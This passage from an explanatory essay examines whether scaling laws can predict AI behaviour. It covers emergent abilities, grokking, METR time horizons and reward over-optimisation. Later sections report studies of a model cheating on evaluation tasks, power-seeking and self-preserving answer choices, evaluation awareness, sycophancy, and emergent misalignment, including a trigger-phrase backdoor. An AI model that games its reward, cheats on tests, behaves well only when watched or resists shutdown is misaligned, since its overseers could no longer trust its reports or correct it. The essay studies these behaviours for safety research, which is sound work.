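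On the two exam collections, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right option or the Brier score, for which lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this doesn't reflect knowledge of the answers. If the right answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 count as progress. Du and colleagues apply the same argument to four of the LaMDA results and conclude that only the largest model did better than guessing, though this depends on their assumption about how Schaeffer's team had scaled the scores.

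The evidence for a threshold is therefore strongest for multiple-choice exams. Du and colleagues did not try continuous scores on GSM8K, where a model must get a whole chain of reasoning right, so the scoring rule could still explain the jump there. The threshold of 2.2 depends on their training text and tokeniser, so it is not a general constant.

### Many skills, each learned at once

A smooth loss and sudden abilities are compatible if models learn a very large number of separate skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. They also assume that the fraction of predictions that use the *k*-th skill is

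*p*ₖ = *k*^(−(α+1))/ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of *k*^(−(α+1)) over all *k*, which makes the fractions add up to 1. Let the loss on a prediction be *b* if the model lacks the skill and *a* if it has it. With the first *n* skills, the mean loss is

*L*ₙ = *a* + (*b* − *a*)(*p*ₙ₊₁ + *p*ₙ₊₂ + …)

For large *n*, the integral of *k*^(−(α+1)) from *n* to infinity, which is *n*^(−α)/α, closely approximates the sum of those powers. This gives

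*L*ₙ − *a* ≈ (*b* − *a*) *n*^(−α)/(α ζ(α+1))

so the excess loss falls as *n*^(−α). The arithmetic is the same as in the theory based on the spectrum of the data, but here the model learns each term all at once. If α is 1, for example, about one prediction in 4,100 uses the fiftieth skill. Learning it lowers the loss on those predictions from *b* to *a* in one step, but lowers the mean by only 1/4,100 of that difference.

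If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, *n*, is proportional to model size, and the size exponent is α. If a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, *n* grows as *D*^(1/(α+1)), where *D* is the amount of data, and the data exponent is α/(α+1). The data exponent should therefore be smaller than the size exponent. The size exponent in the Besiroglu refit is 0.35, so the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a "domino" model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training time. This makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to the refit.

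Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 tasks. Each input specified one task and contained 100 random bits, and the answer was whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Knowing only two of the three bits does not help, so a network cannot improve gradually by using more of them. The frequencies of the tasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. As the team increased the network size or the amount of data, the loss on each task dropped abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the mean loss followed a power law.

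The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, the loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. This suggestion makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve, and they acknowledge that a smooth process may be the simpler explanation.

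They also looked for the skills directly by grouping tokens on which the loss had similar gradients. If each group represents a skill, group size should fall with rank as a power law. The measured exponent was −1.24, compared with −1.08 expected from the loss curve, and they estimated an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Even an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, a range so wide that the test was very unlikely to fail.

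Later work has found more jumps of this kind. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which measuring the loss separately for different groups of examples revealed abrupt improvements that the average had hidden. It also describes models that learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, so the order of learning may depend on prerequisites as well as frequency.

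### Chance differences between runs

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance, and not only size, data or loss, can determine whether a model has an ability. They trained small transformers to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size they trained 200 copies that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data.

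At many model sizes, the accuracy scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. As the models grew, the share of copies in the high cluster increased gradually, but the most common score jumped once that cluster became the larger one. The two clusters also appeared with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

There was also a real threshold at three layers or two attention heads per layer, where successful copies suddenly began to appear. But most copies succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one model per size would probably have overestimated the threshold.

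Training hundreds of large models was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of the pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, each with its final attention layer and output layer randomised differently. They trained each copy further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU, most copies scored near zero. With 10 percent, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. With more than 20 percent, every copy reached roughly that level or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did so reliably with only 10 percent MMLU.

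The copies near zero had failed to learn to answer with one of the listed letters, so this jump mostly reflects learning the answer format. The copies shared nearly all of their pretraining, and separately pretrained models might differ more or less than these did. Still, the copies' losses on MMLU formed clusters while their overall training losses formed a single smooth peak, so the split was not visible in the overall loss.

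Suppose that models of four increasing sizes have a 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent chance of success, and that successful models score 90 and the others 5. The average scores are then 22, 39, 56 and 73, which rise steadily with size. But someone who trains one model of each size will see only 5s and 90s. The results might be 5, 5, 90, 90, which looks like emergence, or 5, 90, 5, 90, which looks like noise.

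Researchers therefore cannot predict the score of a single run from scale alone. A law could still give the probability of each outcome, just as an isotope's half-life gives the probability that an atom will decay within a given time. Testing such a law requires repeated runs, but developers seldom train their largest models more than once. Even with 20 runs, a success rate of 60 percent has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

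### Sudden learning within one run

Abilities can also appear suddenly during training, while the model's size stays the same. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The transformers soon got all their training examples right but did badly on new ones. Much later, their accuracy on new examples rose rapidly, a delayed improvement called grokking.

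By examining the weights, the team worked out the algorithm that the network had learned. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it combines their rotations and gives each possible answer *c* a score built from terms of the form

cos(ω(*a* + *b* − *c*))

for a few frequencies ω, all multiples of 2π/113. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, while for wrong answers the terms tend to cancel.

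Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how far it had developed at any point in training. For example, they removed the algorithm's frequencies from the network's output and recorded how much the loss increased. These measures changed gradually through three phases, in which the network memorised the examples, built the algorithm, and then removed what it had memorised. Accuracy rises suddenly at the end of this gradual change because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the memorised answers act as noise that hides the algorithm's results until the last phase.

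Anyone tracking these measures would have had advance warning, but they would have needed to know which algorithm to look for. Nanda and colleagues had learned the algorithm from fully trained networks.

Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, offer a more general account that aims to produce both sudden steps and power laws. They start from the fact that a layer consists of interchangeable units. Swapping two hidden units, or two attention heads, leaves the network's output unchanged. If the weights also start near zero, then under mild further conditions the output *f* for an input *x* is approximately

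*f*(*x*) ≈ *f*₀ + Tr[*WW*ᵀ*A*(*x*)]

Here *f*₀ is the output when all the weights are zero. Each column of *W* holds the weights of one unit, *A*(*x*) is a matrix that depends on the architecture and the input, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In this approximation, the weights affect the output only through the combination *M* = *WW*ᵀ. In the simplest solvable case, *M* separates into independent modes, and the strength *z* of each mode follows

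d*z*/d*t* = *z*(*r* − *cz*)

where *r* and *c* are constants set by the data. The growth of a mode is proportional to its present strength, so one that starts very small stays negligible for a long time. If its starting strength is ε and its final strength is 1, it reaches half strength at about time (1/*r*) ln(1/ε). With ε at one millionth, a mode with *r* = 1 gets there at time 13.8 and one with *r* = 0.5 at time 27.6. The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes only 4.4 and 8.8 units of time. Starting from smaller weights lengthens the waits but not the rises, so the loss falls in more distinct steps.

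With many modes, the steps can merge into a power law. Suppose that, for the mode of rank *k*, *r* is proportional to *k*^(−*v*) and the contribution to the loss is proportional to *k*^(−*u*). By time *t* the network has learned roughly the first *t*^(1/*v*) modes. Summing the contributions of the remaining modes, as in the theory of discrete skills, gives a loss proportional to *t*^(−(*u*−1)/*v*).

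In experiments, the approximation closely matched several kinds of small network when the initial weights had a typical size of 0.01, but visibly departed from them at 0.2. The loss followed the predicted power law for a network whose inputs had the required structure, but not for an ordinary network trained on the raw input. The result concerns only training time and does not explain the scaling laws for model size or data. The approximation also reduces an attention head to a plain average over its inputs, so it leaves out how a transformer selects relevant tokens.

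### Are these phase transitions?

Wei and colleagues compare emergence to a phase transition, such as the condensation of a gas. Physicists describe a phase transition with an order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other. Examples are the magnetisation of iron and the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour. Ziyin and colleagues call *M* an order parameter because its modes start near zero and then grow. But these modes grow at particular times in training, whereas iron becomes magnetic at a particular temperature, regardless of how long it has been at that temperature.

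Model size is also a poor counterpart to temperature. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that physical transitions depend on parameters such as temperature rather than on scale. For example, a bucket of water and a pond freeze at the same temperature.

Du's threshold is a closer match, with the score above chance as the order parameter and the loss in place of temperature. The score grows gradually once the loss falls below the threshold, much as magnetisation grows when iron cools below its critical temperature. Zhao's two clusters are more like samples of supercooled water at the same temperature, some frozen and some still liquid. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues for a real internal reorganisation because several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. This makes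 it less likely that the scoring method caused the abrupt change, but it does not identify a variable that controls the change.

Van der Waals's equation can predict condensation from measurements on a warm gas because attraction between molecules already affects the gas's pressure. Using constants measured on gaseous carbon dioxide, van der Waals calculated a critical temperature of about 32 °C, close to the 31 °C that Thomas Andrews had measured. The ideal gas law has no term for attraction, just as a scaling law for loss has no term for a particular ability. To forecast an ability, a developer needs a measurement that responds to it before the ordinary score does.

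### Has anyone predicted an ability in advance?

A sufficiently fine measure of success can provide this early signal. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 also forecast the model's success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The team extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which reflects an improvement from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000, whereas an ordinary test would show both rates as zero. This works only if the small models succeed occasionally and the logarithm follows a regular curve.

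Models' response to fine-tuning gives another early signal. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues show that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models score above chance, and that with more fine-tuning data, even weaker models can do so. They plot scores against pretraining loss and fit a line that is flat up to a threshold and then rises. They then fit an "emergence law" for how the threshold moves with the amount of fine-tuning data, and extrapolate it to the very small amount that corresponds to a few examples in a prompt. This predicts when models will manage the task without fine-tuning.

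They tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, where larger models were already known to succeed. In some cases it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would perform better than chance. That range is short compared with the factor of 10,000 in compute across which OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's loss. With Hoffmann's constants, four times the compute removes only about 19 percent of the excess loss.

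Michaud and colleagues suggest a way to forecast an ability before any model has shown it. If developers could estimate how often a skill helps predict the training text, they could infer when models would learn it relative to other skills. But it is difficult to identify a skill and measure its frequency, and Michaud and colleagues could do so only crudely with their own clustering.

All these methods also require someone to name the ability first, and even then, repeated failures can wrongly suggest that larger models will fail too. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about five times the compute of the largest earlier models, later beat chance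 without the changes they had proposed.

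## Which laws of behaviour have been proposed so far?

A law of behaviour would predict how often or how well a model does a specified thing, rather than its average loss. Most proposals concern capabilities (what a model can do when someone makes it try). A few concern propensities (what it tends to do unprompted, such as flattering the user). Capabilities are easier to study because hundreds of models have scores on the same tests.

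### A few axes of ability

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed existing models instead of training new ones. They collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and looked for the combinations of scores on which the models differed most. Three combinations accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. The first, a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80 percent. The other two emphasise reasoning and programming.

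Let *S* be a model's position on these three axes. Within a family of models, *S* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *C*:

*S* = θ log *C* + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν. The accuracy *y* on some harder task then depends on *S* alone, by a formula that all families share:

ln[*y*/(1 − *y*)] = *w*·*S* + *b*

where *w* and *b* are constants fitted for that task. Families therefore differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Suppose that, on a single axis, one family has *S* = log₁₀ *C* − 22 and another has *S* = log₁₀ *C* − 21.5. The second family needs less than a third of the compute to reach a given *S*, but at equal *S* the two should do equally well on every task.

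Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and predicted the results of the other 30. The targets included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Although the curves were fitted mostly to poor scores, they correctly predicted where accuracy would rise, and did much better than curves based on compute. The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for the emergent tasks held up. The team's tests on agents, which act over many steps, are weaker evidence, because the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other.

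The proposal does well on generality and on prediction in advance. Three numbers also seem sufficient for tasks that resemble the eight benchmarks. But *S* is calculated from test scores, so a developer cannot set it directly, and the θ and ν of a new family are unknown until some of its models exist. The models also did not come from a controlled experiment, and training on questions like those in the benchmarks might raise *S* without making a model a better agent. Finally, the formula does not specify how much a task can differ from the benchmarks before the forecast fails.

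### What a compute budget can buy

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, from February 2026, concerns the scores that developers can reach after post-training. For each benchmark, it estimates the score that 98 percent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute fall below:

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L*/(1 + e^(−(*a* + *bz*)))

where *z* is log₁₀ *C* and the other letters are fitted constants. The very best score would be a poor target, because one odd model can set it. For example, one version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.83 on the BBH reasoning problems, while the next-best version scored 0.36.

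The team divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, and tested the curve from each period on the models of the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. This match is looser than it seems, because only 2 percent of models should lie above the curve, and an error of 2 points means that either none do or 4 percent do. The error averaged 2.2 points over all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. The tests stayed within ranges of compute that the earlier period already covered, so they show that the curve is stable over time, but not that it extends to larger models.

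The curve failed most clearly on difficult mathematics problems, where too many new models scored above it. Among about 2,400 further models released up to March 2026, the old curves still bounded the best scores on most benchmarks but not on mathematics, so compute alone is not sufficient to predict the best mathematics scores. In a separate fit by model size, the 98 percent level for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on the mathematics test over the period studied. Some of that rise may come from training small models on more data, which takes more compute, but better post-training probably contributed too.

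The paper also found three main axes of ability, but only one clearly rose with compute, whereas Ruan and colleagues had found the trend in all three. Both studies compare released models, so neither isolates the effect of compute. Controlled experiments such as Mayilvahanan's provide better evidence of cause but cover fewer kinds of model. If a new training method raised the attainable scores, more models than expected would score above the limit curve, but this would be visible only after developers had released them.

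### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability in human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took from seconds to many hours. They then had models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

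probability of success = 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*]

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* and *k* are fitted. The probability of success is one half when *t* = *h*, so *h* is called the 50 percent time horizon. If *h* is 60 minutes and *k* is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon is therefore not reliable on tasks that take a person an hour.

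METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release dates of leading models. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about 207 days. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a revised set of tasks, the doubling time depended strongly on the starting year:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth over two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
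| 2024 | 89 days | nearly 300-fold |

So the choice of window changes a two-year forecast by a factor of more than 20. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

Some estimated horizons are also now too long for METR's present tasks, which it considers unreliable above 16 hours. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Even at the fastest rate in the table, horizons would take more than a year to grow from the lower figure to the higher. METR did not regard either figure as robust, and its tracker showed no newer estimate in early September. The measured capability therefore depended on the model's propensity to cheat, which the formula leaves out.

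### Trends over time

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also follows progress by date. It combines results from many benchmarks by fitting an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score. This lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. The highest index value rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that growth was about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has been fairly steady, at about 15 points a year.

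Neither trend resembles an equation of state. If someone pumps up a tyre and records the pressure every minute, the readings may lie on a smooth curve and a short extrapolation may be accurate, but the curve describes the pumping. We need the gas law to work out what happens if the pumping stops or the tyre warms up. Similarly, a model's release date stands in for spending, chips, data and methods, which all changed together. Nobody can change the date and hold these fixed, so the trends fail the tests of sufficiency and intervention even when their forecasts are right. They also include no variable that we could use to predict when growth will slow.

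The formulas behind the trends are better candidates because they could hold whatever the date. METR's curve relates success to a property of the model and a property of the task, and Epoch's index relates a benchmark score to the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. But human working time only partly determines how hard a task is for a model, and an index built from benchmark scores has the same weakness under intervention as Ruan's axes.

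### Too much optimisation

The best-developed law close to behaviour describes what happens when developers optimise a model for a reward that doesn't quite match what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model predicts people's preferences imperfectly, the quality of the answers can rise for a while and then fall as training continues.

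Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "true" reward. They used this model to label the better answer in each pair, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised against these imperfect copies and tracked the true reward.

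They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the original. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, the true reward *R*, relative to its starting value, followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling

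*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest reward-model score is kept. The divergence for this method is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The constants α and β differ between the two methods.

For best-of-*n*, the true reward peaks where its derivative, α − 2β*d*, is zero. This happens at *d* = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the reward peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, it falls to 1.16. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at *d* = e^(α/β − 1).

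Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using at most 1,000 answers per question, and it predicted in advance, with good accuracy, the results for up to 60,000. However, this 60-fold increase in *n* extends *d* only from 2.4 to 3.2. The constants also varied smoothly with the size of the reward model. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell as the reward model grew, so the team could predict the peak in true reward for different sizes. The language model's size mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

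Gao and colleagues suspect that the true reward falls because optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for instance, the reward model might keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length had stopped helping. Independent errors with a bell-shaped distribution would not explain the fall, because picking high scores would then select partly for lucky errors, but the true reward would keep rising.

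*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences between answers. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, but a quadratic in *d*, which is essentially the best-of-*n* formula, did about as well. The evidence therefore supports a rise and then a fall in quality, and *d* as the right variable, more strongly than it supports the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

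Gao's team found no comparably clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of *n* such draws lies about σ√(2 ln *n*) above the average, and since the divergence *K* of best-of-*n* is close to ln *n*, the gain grows roughly as √*K*. The data set a second limit, because *M* comparisons give information about at most 2*M* answers. The gain cannot exceed

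σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about 2.3 more nats of divergence, or roughly ten times as many sampled answers.

They tested the dependence on data with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest reward model they trained, the peak true reward fitted a straight line in √(ln *M*) with an *R*² of 0.992. A line in ln *M* fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but a line in √*M* fitted less well, at 0.803. With noisy labels the fits were looser, with *R*² between 0.947 and 0.963. If the law continues to hold, raising *M* from 300,000 to 3 million would add only about 30 percent of the gain from raising it from 600 to 300,000. The theory explains the rise and the ceiling but not the fall, because its bound levels off without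 declining.

Over-optimisation does better on the five tests than most proposals about behaviour. The evidence under intervention is good because the experimenters set *n*, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The general shape has also appeared with several training methods and kinds of model. But *d* is not a state variable, because the true reward at a given *d* depends on the method used. Reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same effect. The law's limits are also uncertain, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may fail once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. All these experiments used another model's judgment as the true reward, so they don't measure any difference between that judgment and what people want.

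### Forecasting rare behaviour

A behaviour that never appears when a developer tests a model on a thousand requests could still occur every day once millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this risk from requests that come close to producing the behaviour.

Each request has some probability *p* of producing the behaviour if someone repeats it many times. For most requests *p* is tiny, so the risk comes mainly from the few with the highest values. Let *Q*(*n*) be the value that only one request in *n* exceeds. The team converts each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions take one of a few standard forms. In the form that Jones and colleagues assume, the share of requests above a high score ψ falls as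 e^(*b* − *k*ψ), with *k* and *b* constant. Setting that share to 1/*n* gives ψ = (ln *n* + *b*)/*k*, and therefore

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A* *n*^(−1/*k*), with *A* = e^(−*b*/*k*)

The logarithm of the highest probabilities follows a power law. Suppose that the one-in-100 request has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 request has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and it should shrink by a third again with each further factor of ten in the number of requests. The one-in-10,000 request would then have a probability of about 0.002, and the one-in-100,000 request about 0.017.

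Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each test. In one experiment, they used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method that used only the ten highest scores.

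Another experiment measured something closer to a propensity. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job, and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is where a developer most needs a forecast. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does when it acts freely.

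This method has only two fitted constants and predicts events that did not occur in the test. The form held for several behaviours, though only in models from Anthropic. The constants describe one model and one source of requests, so a developer who changes either must measure them again. The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in requests, while a popular model receives billions. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later requests would come from the same distribution as the test requests, and did not study what happens when users adapt to the model's refusals.

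### Do propensities change with size?

A scaling law for a propensity would let a developer predict how a larger model will behave by measuring smaller ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) claims such a law for evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. If this ability grows with size, larger models might behave well only when tested.

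They measured it with a probe, a direction in a model's internal activations that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the best layer's AUROC tended to be further from 0.5 in larger models, and the team called this relationship a power law.

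The evidence for a power law is weak. An AUROC can't differ from chance by more than 0.5, so no rising power law can continue for long. Larger models have more layers, so they have more chances to get a high score by luck. Of the families in the main comparison, only Gemma 3 had more than two sizes, and its largest model was an outlier. The team also left out the Qwen models, which showed no increase with size, because it suspected that their training data had included benchmark questions. This is the kind of after-the-fact exception that Earman and Roberts warn about.

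In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) retested the claim with more model sizes per family, including the Qwen family. Manek also asked the models directly whether each of 400 prompts came from a test.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 56% |
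| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.59 | 51% |

The probe's score rises and then falls in Qwen and declines steadily in Gemma 2. With 400 prompts, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.025, so the drop from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 7-billion-parameter one is probably real. Two checks found no sign of memorised test questions, which weakens the reason for leaving Qwen out. The probe's scores also don't match the accuracy of the models' answers. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters had the highest AUROC, 0.87, but its answers were no better than guessing.

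*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined, from four families. This separability therefore seems general, but its proposed dependence on model size does not.

The evidence on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, is similarly mixed. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues reported that larger Anthropic models more often repeated a user's stated opinions back to them. Jerry Wei and colleagues found a similar trend in Google's PaLM models in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), but a little extra fine-tuning reduced the habit. Fine-tuning thus changed the behaviour without changing the model's size, as it often does with calibration. In *OpenAI API Base Models Are Not Sycophantic,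 at Any Size* (2023), the blogger nostalgebraist tried Perez's questions on OpenAI's pretrained models and did not find the trend.

### A small change with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides code with security flaws without disclosing them. The fine-tuned model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

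Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The broad change therefore depended on both the code and the context in which the assistant wrote it. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. That model misbehaved mainly when the phrase appeared, so a test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

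Other models show the effect too, but its size varies. It was weaker in the open models that Betley's team tried. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice and other harmful guidance. It appeared in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and misalignment rates were as high as 40 percent.

Emergent misalignment passes the test of intervention, because the experimenters changed the training examples and compared the results. It also appears in several model families. But no formula yet gives the rate of bad answers from measurable properties of the examples, and nobody can predict which narrow datasets will cause a broad change. Models trained on insecure code behaved differently depending on whether the examples included a legitimate request for it, even though the models had the same size,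 pretraining and number of fine-tuning examples, so those quantities alone do not determine how a model behaves.

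## What would a law of behaviour need?

An engineer can use the gas law to show that an air tank is safe without tracking individual molecules. If the tank holds air at 10 bar and 300 K and can withstand 15 bar, it is safe below 450 K, the temperature at which the air would reach that pressure. Laws about behaviour could support safety claims about AI systems in the same way. A developer would measure a few quantities, calculate how often a model will do some harmful thing, and release the model only if the rate is low enough, without needing to understand how it works inside.

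### From a law to a safety claim

The argument needs four premises:

1. The rate of the behaviour is a function of a few measurable quantities.
2. The developer knows this function and its typical error.
3. The developer knows the conditions under which the function holds.
4. The model stays within those conditions after its release.

The scaling law nearly meets these conditions for the loss itself, as long as the developer keeps to one recipe and tunes the runs well, but the law's limits are poorly known. The condition about release hardly matters here because developers measure the loss on text from the same source as the training text.

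None of this carries over to behaviour. Two models with the same size, data and loss can act very differently after post-training, so those quantities don't determine the rate of any particular behaviour, such as refusal or deception. A formula for loss holds within certain ranges of model size and data, but behaviour also depends on what people ask and which tools the model can use. After release, users write their own requests, which may not resemble the developer's tests.

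Relying on a few quantities is especially demanding, because everything left out must have little effect. Swapping the velocities of two air molecules, for example, does not change the pressure in a tank. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, call this property separation of scales and hope to use methods adapted from the renormalisation group to establish it for networks. They want guarantees that, for a given coarse description of the network, no change confined to the neglected details can alter a chosen quantity by more than ε. If a behaviour must occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, ε has to be smaller than 0.0001.

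Greenspan and colleagues propose to test a claim that certain details are irrelevant by disturbing those details and measuring how much the chosen quantity changes. Random disturbances could easily miss the few details that matter. Greenspan and colleagues also stress that only some systems are insensitive to such details, and they expect rigorous versions of these claims to come first in toy models. The insecure-code experiments are a reason for doubt, since a little fine-tuning had broad effects.

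More modestly, Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to predict the average case accurately rather than bound the worst case. Accurate average-case predictions could support a claim that a behaviour is rare, but not that it never happens.

### Requirements and how to test them

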